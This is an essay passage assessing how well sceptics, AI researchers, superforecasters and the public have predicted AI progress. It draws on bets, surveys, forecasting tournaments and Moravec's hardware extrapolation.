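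In a later essay, Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, contrasted two schools of AI. One treated minds as machines for manipulating symbols and relied on logic, while the other simulated neurons and relied on learning and statistics. The brothers were more sympathetic to the second, but thought a network could generalize as people do only if it had a humanlike body and humanlike needs. Language models can carry on a great deal of ordinary conversation without either, although they learned to do so from text written by people who had both.

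### Lighthill's two months

In 1972 the Science Research Council, which funded British university research, asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill for an independent view of AI. He spent two months reading about the field and writing to researchers, and called his assessment "highly personal". The council published it with replies from other scientists as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). McCarthy remarked in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill said he had no previous acquaintance with the field and listed many authors without citing specific papers.

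Lighthill's main technical argument was the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities a program must consider as it is given more facts. For example, there are 120 ways to choose three facts from ten, but about 166 million ways to choose three from a thousand. He concluded that programs worked only when their designers supplied a lot of detailed knowledge about the particular problem, and that general-purpose methods were therefore unlikely to succeed.

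He said that reading handwriting appeared "completely out of reach", that the money spent on recognizing ordinary speech had been wasted, and that the prospects for commercially useful translation were poor. He saw negligible hope that robots would approach human hand-eye coordination.

He was right about nearly all of this in the 1970s. By the late 1990s, however, banks were using neural networks to read handwritten cheques, and anyone could buy dictation software for a home computer. Useful automatic translation became free online in the following decade. His judgement of robots has aged best, since no robot in 2026 comes close to an eight-year-old's all-round ability.

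According to the encyclopedia entry *Lighthill report*, Lighthill also expected researchers to abandon robot-building as a basic science within 25 years, and the rest of AI to be absorbed partly into engineering and partly into psychology and neurobiology, but that did not happen. He defended his views against McCarthy, Michie and the psychologist Richard Gregory in a televised debate in June 1973, and died in 1998, as the 25 years were ending.

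His argument failed on learning, where he had been most dismissive. He thought a machine could learn to recognize words from many speakers only if the vocabulary was tiny, such as the ten digits. He was right that useful programs would need huge amounts of human knowledge, but today's models learned it from text and other data instead of getting it from programmers.

Lighthill was far more accurate about timing than the optimists who wrote to him. "Able and respected scientists" had told him that an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He did not name them and presumably chose the most striking letters. In Michie's poll of the same year, the largest group of computer scientists expected to wait more than fifty years, so his caution was closer to ordinary opinion in the field than his critics made it seem.

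A sceptic who advises a funder can also help make their own forecast come true. The report led Britain to lose confidence in AI for almost a decade. But work continued elsewhere, and one historian Muehlhauser quotes calls the years from 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes" for AI. British cuts therefore can't explain why machines took so long to read handwriting. Bushell (2025), in *Brain boxes*, cites the episode as a precedent for today's argument about whether AI is a financial bubble.

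### Hofstadter and the bored chess program

Douglas Hofstadter is only partly an outsider, because he trained as a physicist but became a cognitive scientist and has built AI programs. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he guessed that no program that could only play chess would ever beat everyone. He thought programs with general intelligence might one day do so, but that they might refuse a game because they were bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry.

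Hofstadter claimed that a program would need a whole mind to become chess champion, though he did not deny that machines could think. Deep Blue was the kind of program he had ruled out, since it could not discuss poetry or anything else. After it beat Kasparov in one game in 1996, Hofstadter told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realized that it did not.

It was fair to conclude, once machines had succeeded at chess, that chess never needed intelligence. But if a sceptic concludes the same about every task at which machines succeed, no result can count against the sceptic's view of machines, and a reader can learn nothing about machines from it.

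Hofstadter eventually changed his view of machines. In June 2022 he wrote in *The Economist* about nonsense questions that he and a colleague had asked GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. Asked when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time, it gave a date. He concluded that the model had no idea that it had no idea what it was saying. But a year later, on the podcast *Getting2Alpha*, he said that some of his core beliefs were collapsing and that AI might soon leave human beings far behind. He had always thought this possible in principle, but too distant to worry about.

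Hofstadter gave no date or test in 2023, so his new view can't be scored. His change of mind was also less sudden than it looks. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher and his former student, says he told a meeting at Google in 2014 that he was terrified by AI's progress.

### Chomsky and the stubborn John

On 8 March 2023 the linguist Noam Chomsky, with Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull, published "The False Promise of ChatGPT" in the *New York Times*. They argued that programs like ChatGPT learn which words are likely to occur together, while a mind looks for explanations, and that such programs could describe and predict but could not reason about what is not the case or what could not be the case. They also thought that because the programs could not explain the rules of English syntax, they might well misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" as meaning that John will not talk to anyone.

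Readers soon reported that ChatGPT correctly interpreted the example sentence as meaning that talking to John is no use. The authors had written only that such programs "may well" get it wrong, so one right answer did not refute them, but their example no longer supported their argument. In *Large Linguistic Models*, Beguš, Dąbkowski and Rhodes later tested whether models could analyse sentences as a linguist does, for instance by drawing their structure as a tree. OpenAI's o1 did this much better than earlier models.

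More interestingly, Chomsky and his co-authors claim in the essay that language models would learn possible and impossible languages equally well, and so could tell us nothing about human language. Chomsky believes that children are born able to learn only certain kinds of grammar, and a language is impossible in this sense if its grammar is of any other kind. No human language, for example, places a marker exactly four words after the verb.

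*Mission: Impossible Language Models* (Kallini et al., 2024) tested this by rewriting English text according to unnatural rules, including one that counted words after the verb, and training a separate copy of a small model, GPT-2, on each version. The model learned the impossible languages less well than ordinary English, by margins that ranged from small to wide. Ziv and colleagues (2025) tried a wider range of languages and found that the models often failed to separate possible languages from impossible ones. The question therefore remains open, but it concerns how closely models resemble people rather than how capable they are.

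The claim about reasoning has done much worse. A mathematical proof shows that something could not be otherwise, and by the end of 2026 Claude had supplied key steps in a proof that a computer has checked line by line. Chomsky repeated the argument about impossible languages in interviews in spring 2023. He had a severe stroke that June and has not responded to the later results.

### Marcus and his bets

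The psychologist Gary Marcus, who studied how children learn language before founding two AI companies, has made more checkable claims than any other sceptic here. He has never said that human-level AI is impossible. In "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", published in *Nautilus* in March 2022, he argued that training neural networks on more and more data would not by itself make them reliable, and that developers needed to combine them with programs that manipulate symbols. Models have improved so much since then that the title looks wrong. His complaint about reliability has held up better, because models still make things up.

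In May 2022 Elon Musk wrote that he would be surprised if there were no AGI by 2029, and Marcus offered to bet him $100,000. With the computer scientist Ernest Davis, Marcus proposed five tests. AI would have to follow a film, answer questions about a novel, cook in any kitchen, write 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description, and turn any published mathematical proof into a form that a computer could check. Musk would win if AI passed at least three. He never accepted the bet, but the tests still provide a useful prediction with a deadline. At the end of 2026, AI seems closest to passing the mathematics test and furthest from passing the cooking test.

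Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, did accept a bet in December 2024. If AI can do eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity, and if not, Brundage gives $20,000. The list includes most of the earlier tests and adds harder ones, such as writing a Pulitzer-worthy book, writing an Oscar-worthy screenplay and making a Nobel-worthy scientific discovery, each with little or no human help. AI can fail only two tasks, so it must do at least one of those three for Brundage to win.

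At these stakes, and considering only the money, the bet was worthwhile for Brundage if he put his chance of winning above 20,000 ÷ 22,000, or 91%, and for Marcus if he put his own above 9%, though both may also have wanted the publicity. The bet remains open at the end of 2026. The year's mathematical results help Brundage, but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis would probably not count as needing little human help, because Alpöge chose the approach.

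Some of Marcus's predictions can already be checked. In March 2024 he expected that by the end of the year there would be seven to ten models at about the level of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, along with a price war, no large advance and no reliable way to stop models making up facts. Most of this was right, but the prediction of no large advance is doubtful because in September OpenAI released o1, which was much better at mathematics and programming.

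Marcus says that recent systems support his view because many of them run ordinary code or use other symbolic tools. He is partly right, since Lean, the language of the Riemann proof, is such a tool. But the model that helped write the proof learned its mathematics largely from data, the approach he had described as hitting a wall.

### Clarke's rule

The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke proposed in *Profiles of the Future* (1962) that a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right when he says something is possible, and very probably wrong when he says it is impossible. He had good examples, including the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who, shortly before the Wright brothers flew, doubted that a practical flying machine was possible.

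The rule would appear to work however good the scientists' judgement was, because an undated denial can be proved wrong but never proved right. Suppose scientists call a hundred things impossible and are right about ninety. Once engineers have built the other ten, anyone counting only settled cases will find that the scientists were wrong every time.

The sceptics in this section are also a poor test, because they are famous, partly for having been wrong. Armstrong, in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, made a similar choice when he and two colleagues took Dreyfus as one of five case studies. And few of these sceptics said "impossible" without qualification:

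| Sceptic | Current methods will fail | It will take a long time | Machines can never do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus | Right | Right | Not claimed for all machines; wrong about digital computers if taken literally |
| Lighthill | Right about the 1970s | Mostly right | Not claimed |
| Hofstadter | Not his main point | Right in 1979 | Wrong about pure chess programs |
| Chomsky and co-authors | Wrong about reasoning in mathematics | Not claimed | Claimed only for programs of this kind |
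| Marcus | Partly right about reliability | Open | Not claimed |

A better example of a flat denial is a 1961 book by the librarian Mortimer Taube. Muehlhauser reports that Taube thought Gödel's incompleteness theorem ruled out machine intelligence. Gödel proved that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Taube seems never to have explained why this would rule out intelligence in machines but not in brains. He also argued that translation needs intuition, which computers can't have. Translation programs have since refuted this argument, because either translation doesn't need intuition or computers can have it.

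These cases only weakly support Clarke's rule, but they do suggest that sceptics have been more reliable when they said "not soon" than when they said "cannot". Dreyfus and Lighthill were much closer on timing than Simon or Good. Their success should count for less, though, because someone who answered "not soon" every year from 1957, without looking at any evidence, would have been right about human-level AI for decades. That person would also have missed the arrival of fluent conversation and research-level mathematics.

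### What a change of mind adds

Hofstadter's reversal in 2023, like that of the converted sceptic in the earlier example, is better evidence than a new statement from a lifelong enthusiast. It is stronger still because he gave up a theory as well as a forecast. He had long believed that deep thought depends on loops, in which a mind turns back on itself. He was puzzled that networks that produce each word by passing signals in only one direction could do so well, and he admitted that this might show he had been naive.

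Hofstadter's reversal also removes his earlier doubts as evidence. Suppose a reader would have given human-level AI by 2040 a 30% chance but lowered it to 22% because of those doubts. If Hofstadter no longer stands by them, the reader should go back to 30%. If his new fear then has a likelihood ratio of 2, the chance rises to 46%. Readers who had deferred to his doubts should therefore change their minds more than readers who had never heard of him, who would move only from 30% to 46%.

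But reversals make news, and sceptics who stay sceptical do not. Suppose there are forty prominent sceptics, each with a 10% chance of converting if human-level AI is coming by 2040 and a 2% chance if it is not, and that they decide independently. A single conversion, looked at alone, has a ratio of 5. If exactly one of the forty converts, the reader must also count the 39 who saw the same machines and did not:

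5 × (0.90 ÷ 0.98)³⁹ ≈ 0.18

On these invented figures, one conversion among forty sceptics should lower the reader's estimate that the machine is coming from 30% to about 7%, because four conversions would be expected if it were. Four conversions would be about 29 times as likely if the machine were coming as if it were not, and would raise the estimate to 93%. Real sceptics influence one another, so the true effect would be smaller in both directions. A report of one famous conversion is still hard to interpret without knowing how many other sceptics did not change their minds.

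Some AI researchers have gone the other way and become skeptics. Around 1970 Terry Winograd wrote SHRDLU, a program that moved imaginary blocks in response to typed English and became one of the most admired in AI. In a 1986 book with Fernando Flores, he concluded, partly under Dreyfus's influence, that computers could not understand language. Readers then had good reason to take him seriously, because he had built such a program himself and was rejecting the work that had made him famous. He was right about programs like his own, but they turned out to be a poor guide to later ones.

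## Do AI researchers predict AI better than other people?

Dreyfus and Lighthill, who built no AI programs, came closer on timing than Simon and Winograd, who built celebrated ones and then misjudged what later machines would do. People remember these four partly because their stories are striking, so we can't tell from them which group predicts better. A fair comparison needs many forecasts from each group, preferably with known results.

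### A finding that rested on the wrong column

For several years the usual answer was that expertise makes no difference. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) reduced each of the 95 public predictions collected by Wang and Potter to a single year for human-level AI, and saw no sign that experts predicted better than non-experts. They reported 62 predictions by experts, 34% of which put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, and 33 by non-experts, 39% of which did. Charts of how many years away each group put human-level AI looked almost identical, and both resembled a chart of 15 predictions that had already failed.

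But Armstrong and Sotala had not compared experts with non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their spreadsheet had no column for whether a person was an expert. It had eight columns for how the person made the prediction, such as with a model, a philosophical argument or "expert authority". The "expert authority" label applied to 62 predictions and not to the other 33, which matched the paper's counts of experts and non-experts. The label seems to have meant that an expert had named a date without giving reasons, or that a non-expert had relied on experts. An AI researcher who supported a date with a model therefore counted as a non-expert. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the mistake.

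The mix-up put Brad Darrach, the *Life* journalist whose quotation Minsky denied, among the experts, and Ben Goertzel and Marcus Hutter, who both work on AGI, among the non-experts. I. J. Good and four others appeared in both groups because the collection held several predictions by each of them.

Grace found only about ten of the 95 entries obviously misclassified, so the label did overlap with real expertise. She still thought the result was weak evidence about experts, because Armstrong and Sotala had really found that predictions resting on expert authority had much the same dates as the rest. This did not surprise her, since the same person often explains a date on one occasion and simply states it on another.

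AI Impacts had meanwhile sorted the people in its cleaned collection by what they worked on. The median dates below come from its *Group Differences in AI Predictions* and cover statements made since 2000. The shares come from Armstrong, who redid his chart with the same four groups after Grace found the error.

| Group | Median date for human-level AI | Share expecting it in 10–25 years | Share expecting it in more than 75 years |
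|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 2031 | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

People outside AI and futurism expected human-level AI fifty years later than ordinary AI researchers did, and ordinary AI researchers expected it almost twenty years later than AGI researchers did.

The samples are tiny, however. Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse" and gave no group sizes, but his percentages fit groups of 13, 22, 15 and 8. If so, only four predictions make up the half of the "others" who expected to wait more than 75 years. AI Impacts' figure for the "others" is also unstable, since it was 2062 rather than 2101 when the organization compared public statements with surveys. One of those surveys, by the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, found little difference between computer scientists and other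 academics.

Even a large, reliable gap between the groups' forecasts would show only that they disagree. Most of the predicted dates are still in the future, so nobody can yet say which group was more accurate.

Armstrong and Sotala also made a second argument that did not depend on the spreadsheet. Drawing on research that included Kahneman and Klein's, they listed ten features that separate the tasks experts do well from those they do badly. Predicting when human-level AI will arrive had only one feature clearly in its favour, that people expect some errors. They also distinguished progress by "grind", which takes money and hard work, from progress by insight, which is much harder to predict. Their example of insight was the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge and Claude solved fourteen years later. Armstrong and Sotala had asked how anyone would estimate when mathematicians would solve it.

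This argument is a reason to trust an AI researcher's predicted date less, but not to trust anyone else's more. Armstrong and Sotala thought a non-expert's prediction should get no benefit of the doubt, and suggested reading it as if the author were unknown. A reader could ask whether it would be as convincing if it came from the Archbishop of Canterbury.

### The 2022 tournament

Better evidence comes from forecasts that have already resolved. Between June and October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and rewarded them for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. Four of them concerned AI's results on well-known tests,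 and Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how likely each group had considered what happened:

| Result that AI achieved | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems for school pupils) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
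| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The specialists did better on all four, but neither group did well. If each row is treated as a yes-or-no question, the specialists have a Brier score of 0.58 and the superforecasters 0.82, both worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50% every time.

In each row, the specialists gave the actual result between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The four questions are not independent, because language models improved at mathematics, general knowledge and reading for largely the same reasons. The results are therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to four, and multiplying the four ratios together, which gives about 65 to 1 in the specialists' favor, would overstate the case for them.

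The climate questions suggest another reason for caution. The climate specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, just as the AI specialists had in their own field, but their forecasts were less accurate than the superforecasters', while the AI specialists' were more accurate. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the specialists' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the specialists. The AI specialists may have known something that the superforecasters didn't, or they may have shared a common tendency to expect a lot from one's own field and happened to work in one that was about to advance very quickly.

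Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could be due to chance. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put a typical member of the public at about the third percentile of the tournament. So subject knowledge and general forecasting skill both seem to make predictions much more accurate than having neither.

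Yet individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, which were to predict no change and to predict that the current trend would continue. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Tetlock's experts had also lost to simple rules, on questions about politics and economics.

Pooling forecasts improved accuracy more than expertise did. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend. These results are a reason to prefer a group's median answer, when one is available, to the view of its most famous member.

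The institute's summary compares specialists with superforecasters, and gives no separate score for groups such as the climate scientists who answered questions about AI. The outsiders in this comparison therefore have a proven record of forecasting, and are very different from the psychologists and philosophers newspapers quote.

A sharper test of the two groups is due in 2030. They forecast whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on the dangers of superintelligence, will affirm by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the specialists 9%. Resolving a forecast by one man's opinion is unusual, but it avoids an argument about definitions.

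### How AI researchers' dates have moved

AI Impacts has asked AI researchers about human-level AI four times since 2016, using nearly the same questions. The table shows the date by which respondents, taken together, gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task, or every occupation, better and more cheaply than people.

| When asked | Researchers | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
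| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The first three rows come from Grace and colleagues, although *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) originally gave the second date for tasks as 2059. AI Impacts did not publish the fourth survey until September 2026, and its figures appear in a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

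For six years the date for tasks barely moved. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a separate survey from late 2019 that also produced an even chance by 2060. As a group, the respondents who had also answered in 2016 had moved from 2062 to 2076, but there were so few of them that this could be chance. Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included ChatGPT's release, the date moved 13 years closer. By December 2024 it had moved another five years closer, so the expected wait had fallen from 45 years to 18 in just over eight years.

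It is sensible to change a forecast in response to new evidence, but a jump of this size means the evidence surprised the researchers. Those who publish at the leading conferences were better placed than almost anyone to foresee language models, and as a group they did not. Forecasters who expect next year's evidence to bring their date forward should bring it forward now, so repeated changes in one direction can be a sign that people are reacting too slowly and that the dates will keep getting earlier. However, there have been only two large changes, and the same surprise may explain both.

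Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents when human-level AI would reach a given probability, and the other half how probable it would be by a given year. In 2023, answers to the first version put an even chance 17 years away, and answers to the second put it 34 years away. That 17-year gap is nearly as large as the whole change in forecasts between 2016 and 2024.

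Grace and colleagues also used a method close to Hanson's, asking researchers how far their own area had come since they began working in it. In 2023 the median answer implied that the area would reach human level in 19 years, compared with Hanson's estimate of 200 to 400 years. Most also said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field, which the researchers Hanson asked had not noticed.

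The survey sample is also a problem. AI Impacts sent its fourth survey to almost 20,000 addresses, and about 10% of recipients replied. It found the addresses in papers from six leading outlets. Staff at the top AI companies now publish less there, so they are probably under-represented, and their views may differ from those of academics. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 and found the academics more sceptical than the company researchers about explosive growth in AI's abilities. The company researchers see the newest systems first, but they also have more to gain if the optimists are right.

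### What happened to the milestones

The surveys also asked about narrower tasks, and some of these forecasts are old enough to check. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the researchers who answered in 2016 expected AI to reach 20 of 32 milestones within ten years.

The AI researchers expected progress in writing and mathematics to take longer than it did. They predicted that AI would write a good high-school essay by 2026, and language models could do so by 2023. They did not expect AI to win the Putnam competition, a difficult mathematics exam for American and Canadian undergraduates, until about 2050. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best student had scored 90. The problems had been public for almost a year by then, but AI's later results in research mathematics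 leave little doubt that the forecast was decades too late.

Forecasts about physical work erred in the opposite direction, expecting progress too soon. The 2016 respondents thought that by about 2022 a robot would fold laundry as well and as fast as a person in a clothes shop, but robots still could not do that several years later. Frey and Osborne's ranking of occupations contained the same error.

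Even in 2023, after ChatGPT, respondents underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. They gave 33 of 39 tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years, but solving a Millennium Prize problem was not among them. Three years later, a mathematician and an AI model had proved the Riemann hypothesis. That proof may not count because a human contributed, but *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026), a survey of young mathematicians, describes the Navier–Stokes solution announced that September as AI-generated.

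Respondents gave later dates in 2023 than in 2016 for 15 of the 18 tasks that appeared in both surveys, but this comparison mixes tasks on which AI fell behind with tasks it had already finished. Grace and colleagues repeated every old task, including any that AI could already do. If researchers had expected AI to master a game by 2020 and it did so in 2019, a 2023 survey that asked how many years remained could only produce a later date.

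### Experts and lay readers

In 2017 the public was more optimistic about AI than the experts, at least by one measure. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, asked three groups when a computer would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The groups were 200 authors from leading AI conferences, 101 robotics experts, and 548 readers of *The Conversation*, a website where academics write for the public.

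| Group | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Robotics experts | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| Lay readers | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |

Walsh, himself an AI researcher, suspected that an earlier survey had made experts look too optimistic. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) had reported an even chance of such a machine by 2040 to 2050. Walsh pointed out that 72 of its 170 respondents came from a conference on AGI, and that people from that conference were far more willing to answer than the rest. The experts in his own survey, most of whom did not work on AGI, gave dates roughly two decades later than Müller and Bostrom's respondents.

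He also described the computer scientist Oren Etzioni's March 2016 survey of 80 Fellows of the main American AI society. Etzioni asked when AI would be much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills. None of the Fellows, who included Geoffrey Hinton, chose "in the next 10 years", and a quarter chose "never". The ten years ended in March 2026 without such a machine, so all 80 were right about the one period that has passed.

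The lay readers' first date, 2026, has also passed without the event, but they gave it only a 10% chance, so they haven't been proved wrong. Their middle date, 2039, given in early 2017, is surprisingly close to later expert opinion. The researchers surveyed by AI Impacts moved their middle date from 2061 in 2016 to 2042 in 2024, even though AI Impacts' definition is stricter. This doesn't show that the lay readers had special insight, since they could have reached their date simply by assuming that technology moves fast. They answered months before Google researchers published the design behind today's language models, so they can't have foreseen the actual route.

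Walsh's lay group was not typical of the public either. They were recruited through an article about a program that beat top poker players, which also described Frey and Osborne's work. Such an article attracts people interested in AI and reminds them of its successes just before they answer. The group judged a median of 37 of 70 occupations to be at risk, the same number as Frey and Osborne's panel.

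More recent evidence points in the opposite direction. Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which puts the same questions to experts, superforecasters and a large sample of the American public. The public expected less progress than the experts did in 71% of the comparisons, according to Portfolio. For example, the median expert thought generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, while the public said 10%. Public opinion may have changed since 2017, but the reversal could equally be due to differences in who answered.

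### The LEAP panel

LEAP comes closest to a direct comparison of AI researchers with experts from other fields. It launched with 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists, 119 specialists in AI policy, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The institute compared the expert groups in pairs on every question where a higher or lower answer meant faster AI progress. Only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference. Chance alone would produce about 20, so the economists and the computer scientists made much the same predictions.

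This agreement contrasts with the large gap between AI researchers and "others" in the old collection, possibly because the economists and policy specialists on LEAP follow AI closely. They had agreed to answer questions about it every month, many of them study it, and they have probably read much of what the computer scientists have read. Economists who follow AI closely seem to expect about the same pace of progress as computer scientists do, but this is little evidence of what a famous economist who doesn't follow AI would expect.

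People within each group disagreed much more than the two groups disagreed with each other. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, gives the panel's answers on whether AI would help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter at 30% or less. Knowing that a speaker is an AI expert is therefore very little help in guessing what they will predict.

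After readers pointed out a mistake, the institute corrected its wording of one widely quoted LEAP result. It had reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance to "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI would write prize-winning novels and compress years of research into days. But the question had asked what percentage of the panel would choose that description in 2030 as the closest match to reality, which is like predicting a candidate's share of the vote rather than the candidate's chance of winning. An expert could answer 23% and still be certain that most of the panel would not choose rapid progress.

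The first results suggest that the experts have again underestimated how fast AI would progress in mathematics. Their median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Spread evenly over the fifteen years from 2025, that is 4% a year, or less than 10% by the end of 2026. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis met that description in November 2026, although the official prize may take years. Only 23% of the experts and 6% of the public expected AI to master FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2030. Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, declared its hardest tier saturated in September 2026.

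The heads of AI companies have made the opposite mistake, overestimating how broad AI's abilities would be. In December 2024 Elon Musk called it increasingly likely that AI would exceed the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. Two months before that deadline, the best system could do 2.5% of the freelance jobs on the Remote Labor Index. In January 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027, a period that has a year left to run.

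In April and May 2026 LEAP asked about AGI itself, which it defined as AI that outperforms a professional in the top tenth of every mainly non-physical occupation. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* puts the median chance that most of the panel will agree AGI exists before 2100 at 80%. Assuming that it does, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Including the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century, the overall chance of AGI by those dates is only about 40% (0.8 × 0.5), so the even-odds dates must be later. In a small Cybernews poll that October, 22.3% of 103 AI researchers said that AGI already exists, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

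Superforecasters were therefore slightly ahead of the experts in 2026, after being much more doubtful in 2022. LEAP's questions about METR's time horizons give a hint of why their answers may deserve attention. A time horizon is the length of a task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI model can complete at a given rate of success. When the survey began, the best model could do software tasks of 1.5 hours with 80% success. The panel predicted the figure for the end of 2026 and the year in which it would reach eight hours:

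| Group | Time horizon at the end of 2026 | Year it reaches eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| General public | 3 hours | 2037 |

All three groups expected the horizon to at least double in about eight months. At that pace, it would go from three hours to eight in roughly another year, so every group should have given a date around the end of 2027 unless it expected progress to slow sharply. The superforecasters came close to that date. The public expected the increase from three hours to eight, which is less than one and a half doublings, to take ten years. Some people may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, but others probably answered the two questions without comparing them. Readers can check whether forecasts are consistent before the result is known, although consistent forecasts can still be wrong.

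Forecasts about the next year or two may never show whose view of human-level AI is right, because two people can agree on next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about when human-level AI will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared people who expected it by 2030 with people who expected it later. Those who expected it later predicted the events of 2025 slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no connection between people's accuracy on short-range questions and their views of the long-term risks.

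## Do forecasts built on trends and models do better than opinion?

In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that simply extended the current trend. Technical forecasters apply the same idea to human-level AI. They choose something they can measure, such as the computing power that a dollar buys, and work out how fast it has been growing. Then they decide what level would be enough for human-level AI and calculate when the trend will reach it. If growth is steady, the calculation is short:

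years to wait = doubling time in years × number of doublings needed

Suppose a quantity doubles every year and has to grow a thousandfold. That takes ten doublings, so the wait is ten years. If it has to grow two-thousandfold instead, the wait is only a year longer. But if it doubles every two years, growing a thousandfold takes twenty years. An error in the growth rate can therefore change the forecast much more than an error in the required level. The formula also doesn't show whether reaching that level would be enough to produce human-level AI.

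### Moravec's retina

The roboticist Hans Moravec made the best-known early calculation of this kind in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He started with the retina, the layer of cells at the back of the eye, because robots already had programs that did similar work. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, sets out the steps. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, roughly ten times a second, and a program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching a retina therefore takes:

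1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions a second

In 1988 Moravec used neuron counts to scale this up to the whole brain, which he took to be equivalent to about 10,000 retinas. The result was 10 trillion operations a second, which *The Universal Robot* equates to the power of ten thousand Cray 2 supercomputers. He calculated that, if progress continued, a $10 million supercomputer would reach this speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. This required the price of computing to fall ten-thousandfold in about twenty years, or by half every eighteen months.

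The weakest step in the calculation is scaling up from the retina to the brain. Moravec (2004) explains in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he later compared volumes instead, because brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones. This raised his estimate tenfold, to 100 trillion operations a second. But when the price of computing halves every eighteen months, a tenfold underestimate delays the date by only five years, and a thousandfold underestimate by fifteen.

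The hardware arrived ahead of schedule. By Moravec's account, Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers in 2004 for about $6 million and measured more than 10 trillion operations a second. In November 2020 Sony began selling the PlayStation 5, a games console of about that speed, for $499. Neither machine had anything like a human mind. Most of the uncertainty was therefore in the assumption that researchers with enough computing power would soon find the right programs, rather than in the arithmetic.

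Moravec had some evidence for this assumption. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he argued that AI tends to improve as fast as the computers available to researchers. Robots began to drive long distances in the 1990s, when roboticists' computers became up to a hundred times as fast. His calculation also improved on expert opinion. In the early 1970s his adviser, John McCarthy, thought existing computers were powerful enough and that AI lacked only theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec estimated that computers needed to be about a million times as powerful, and later progress in AI has depended heavily on faster computers.

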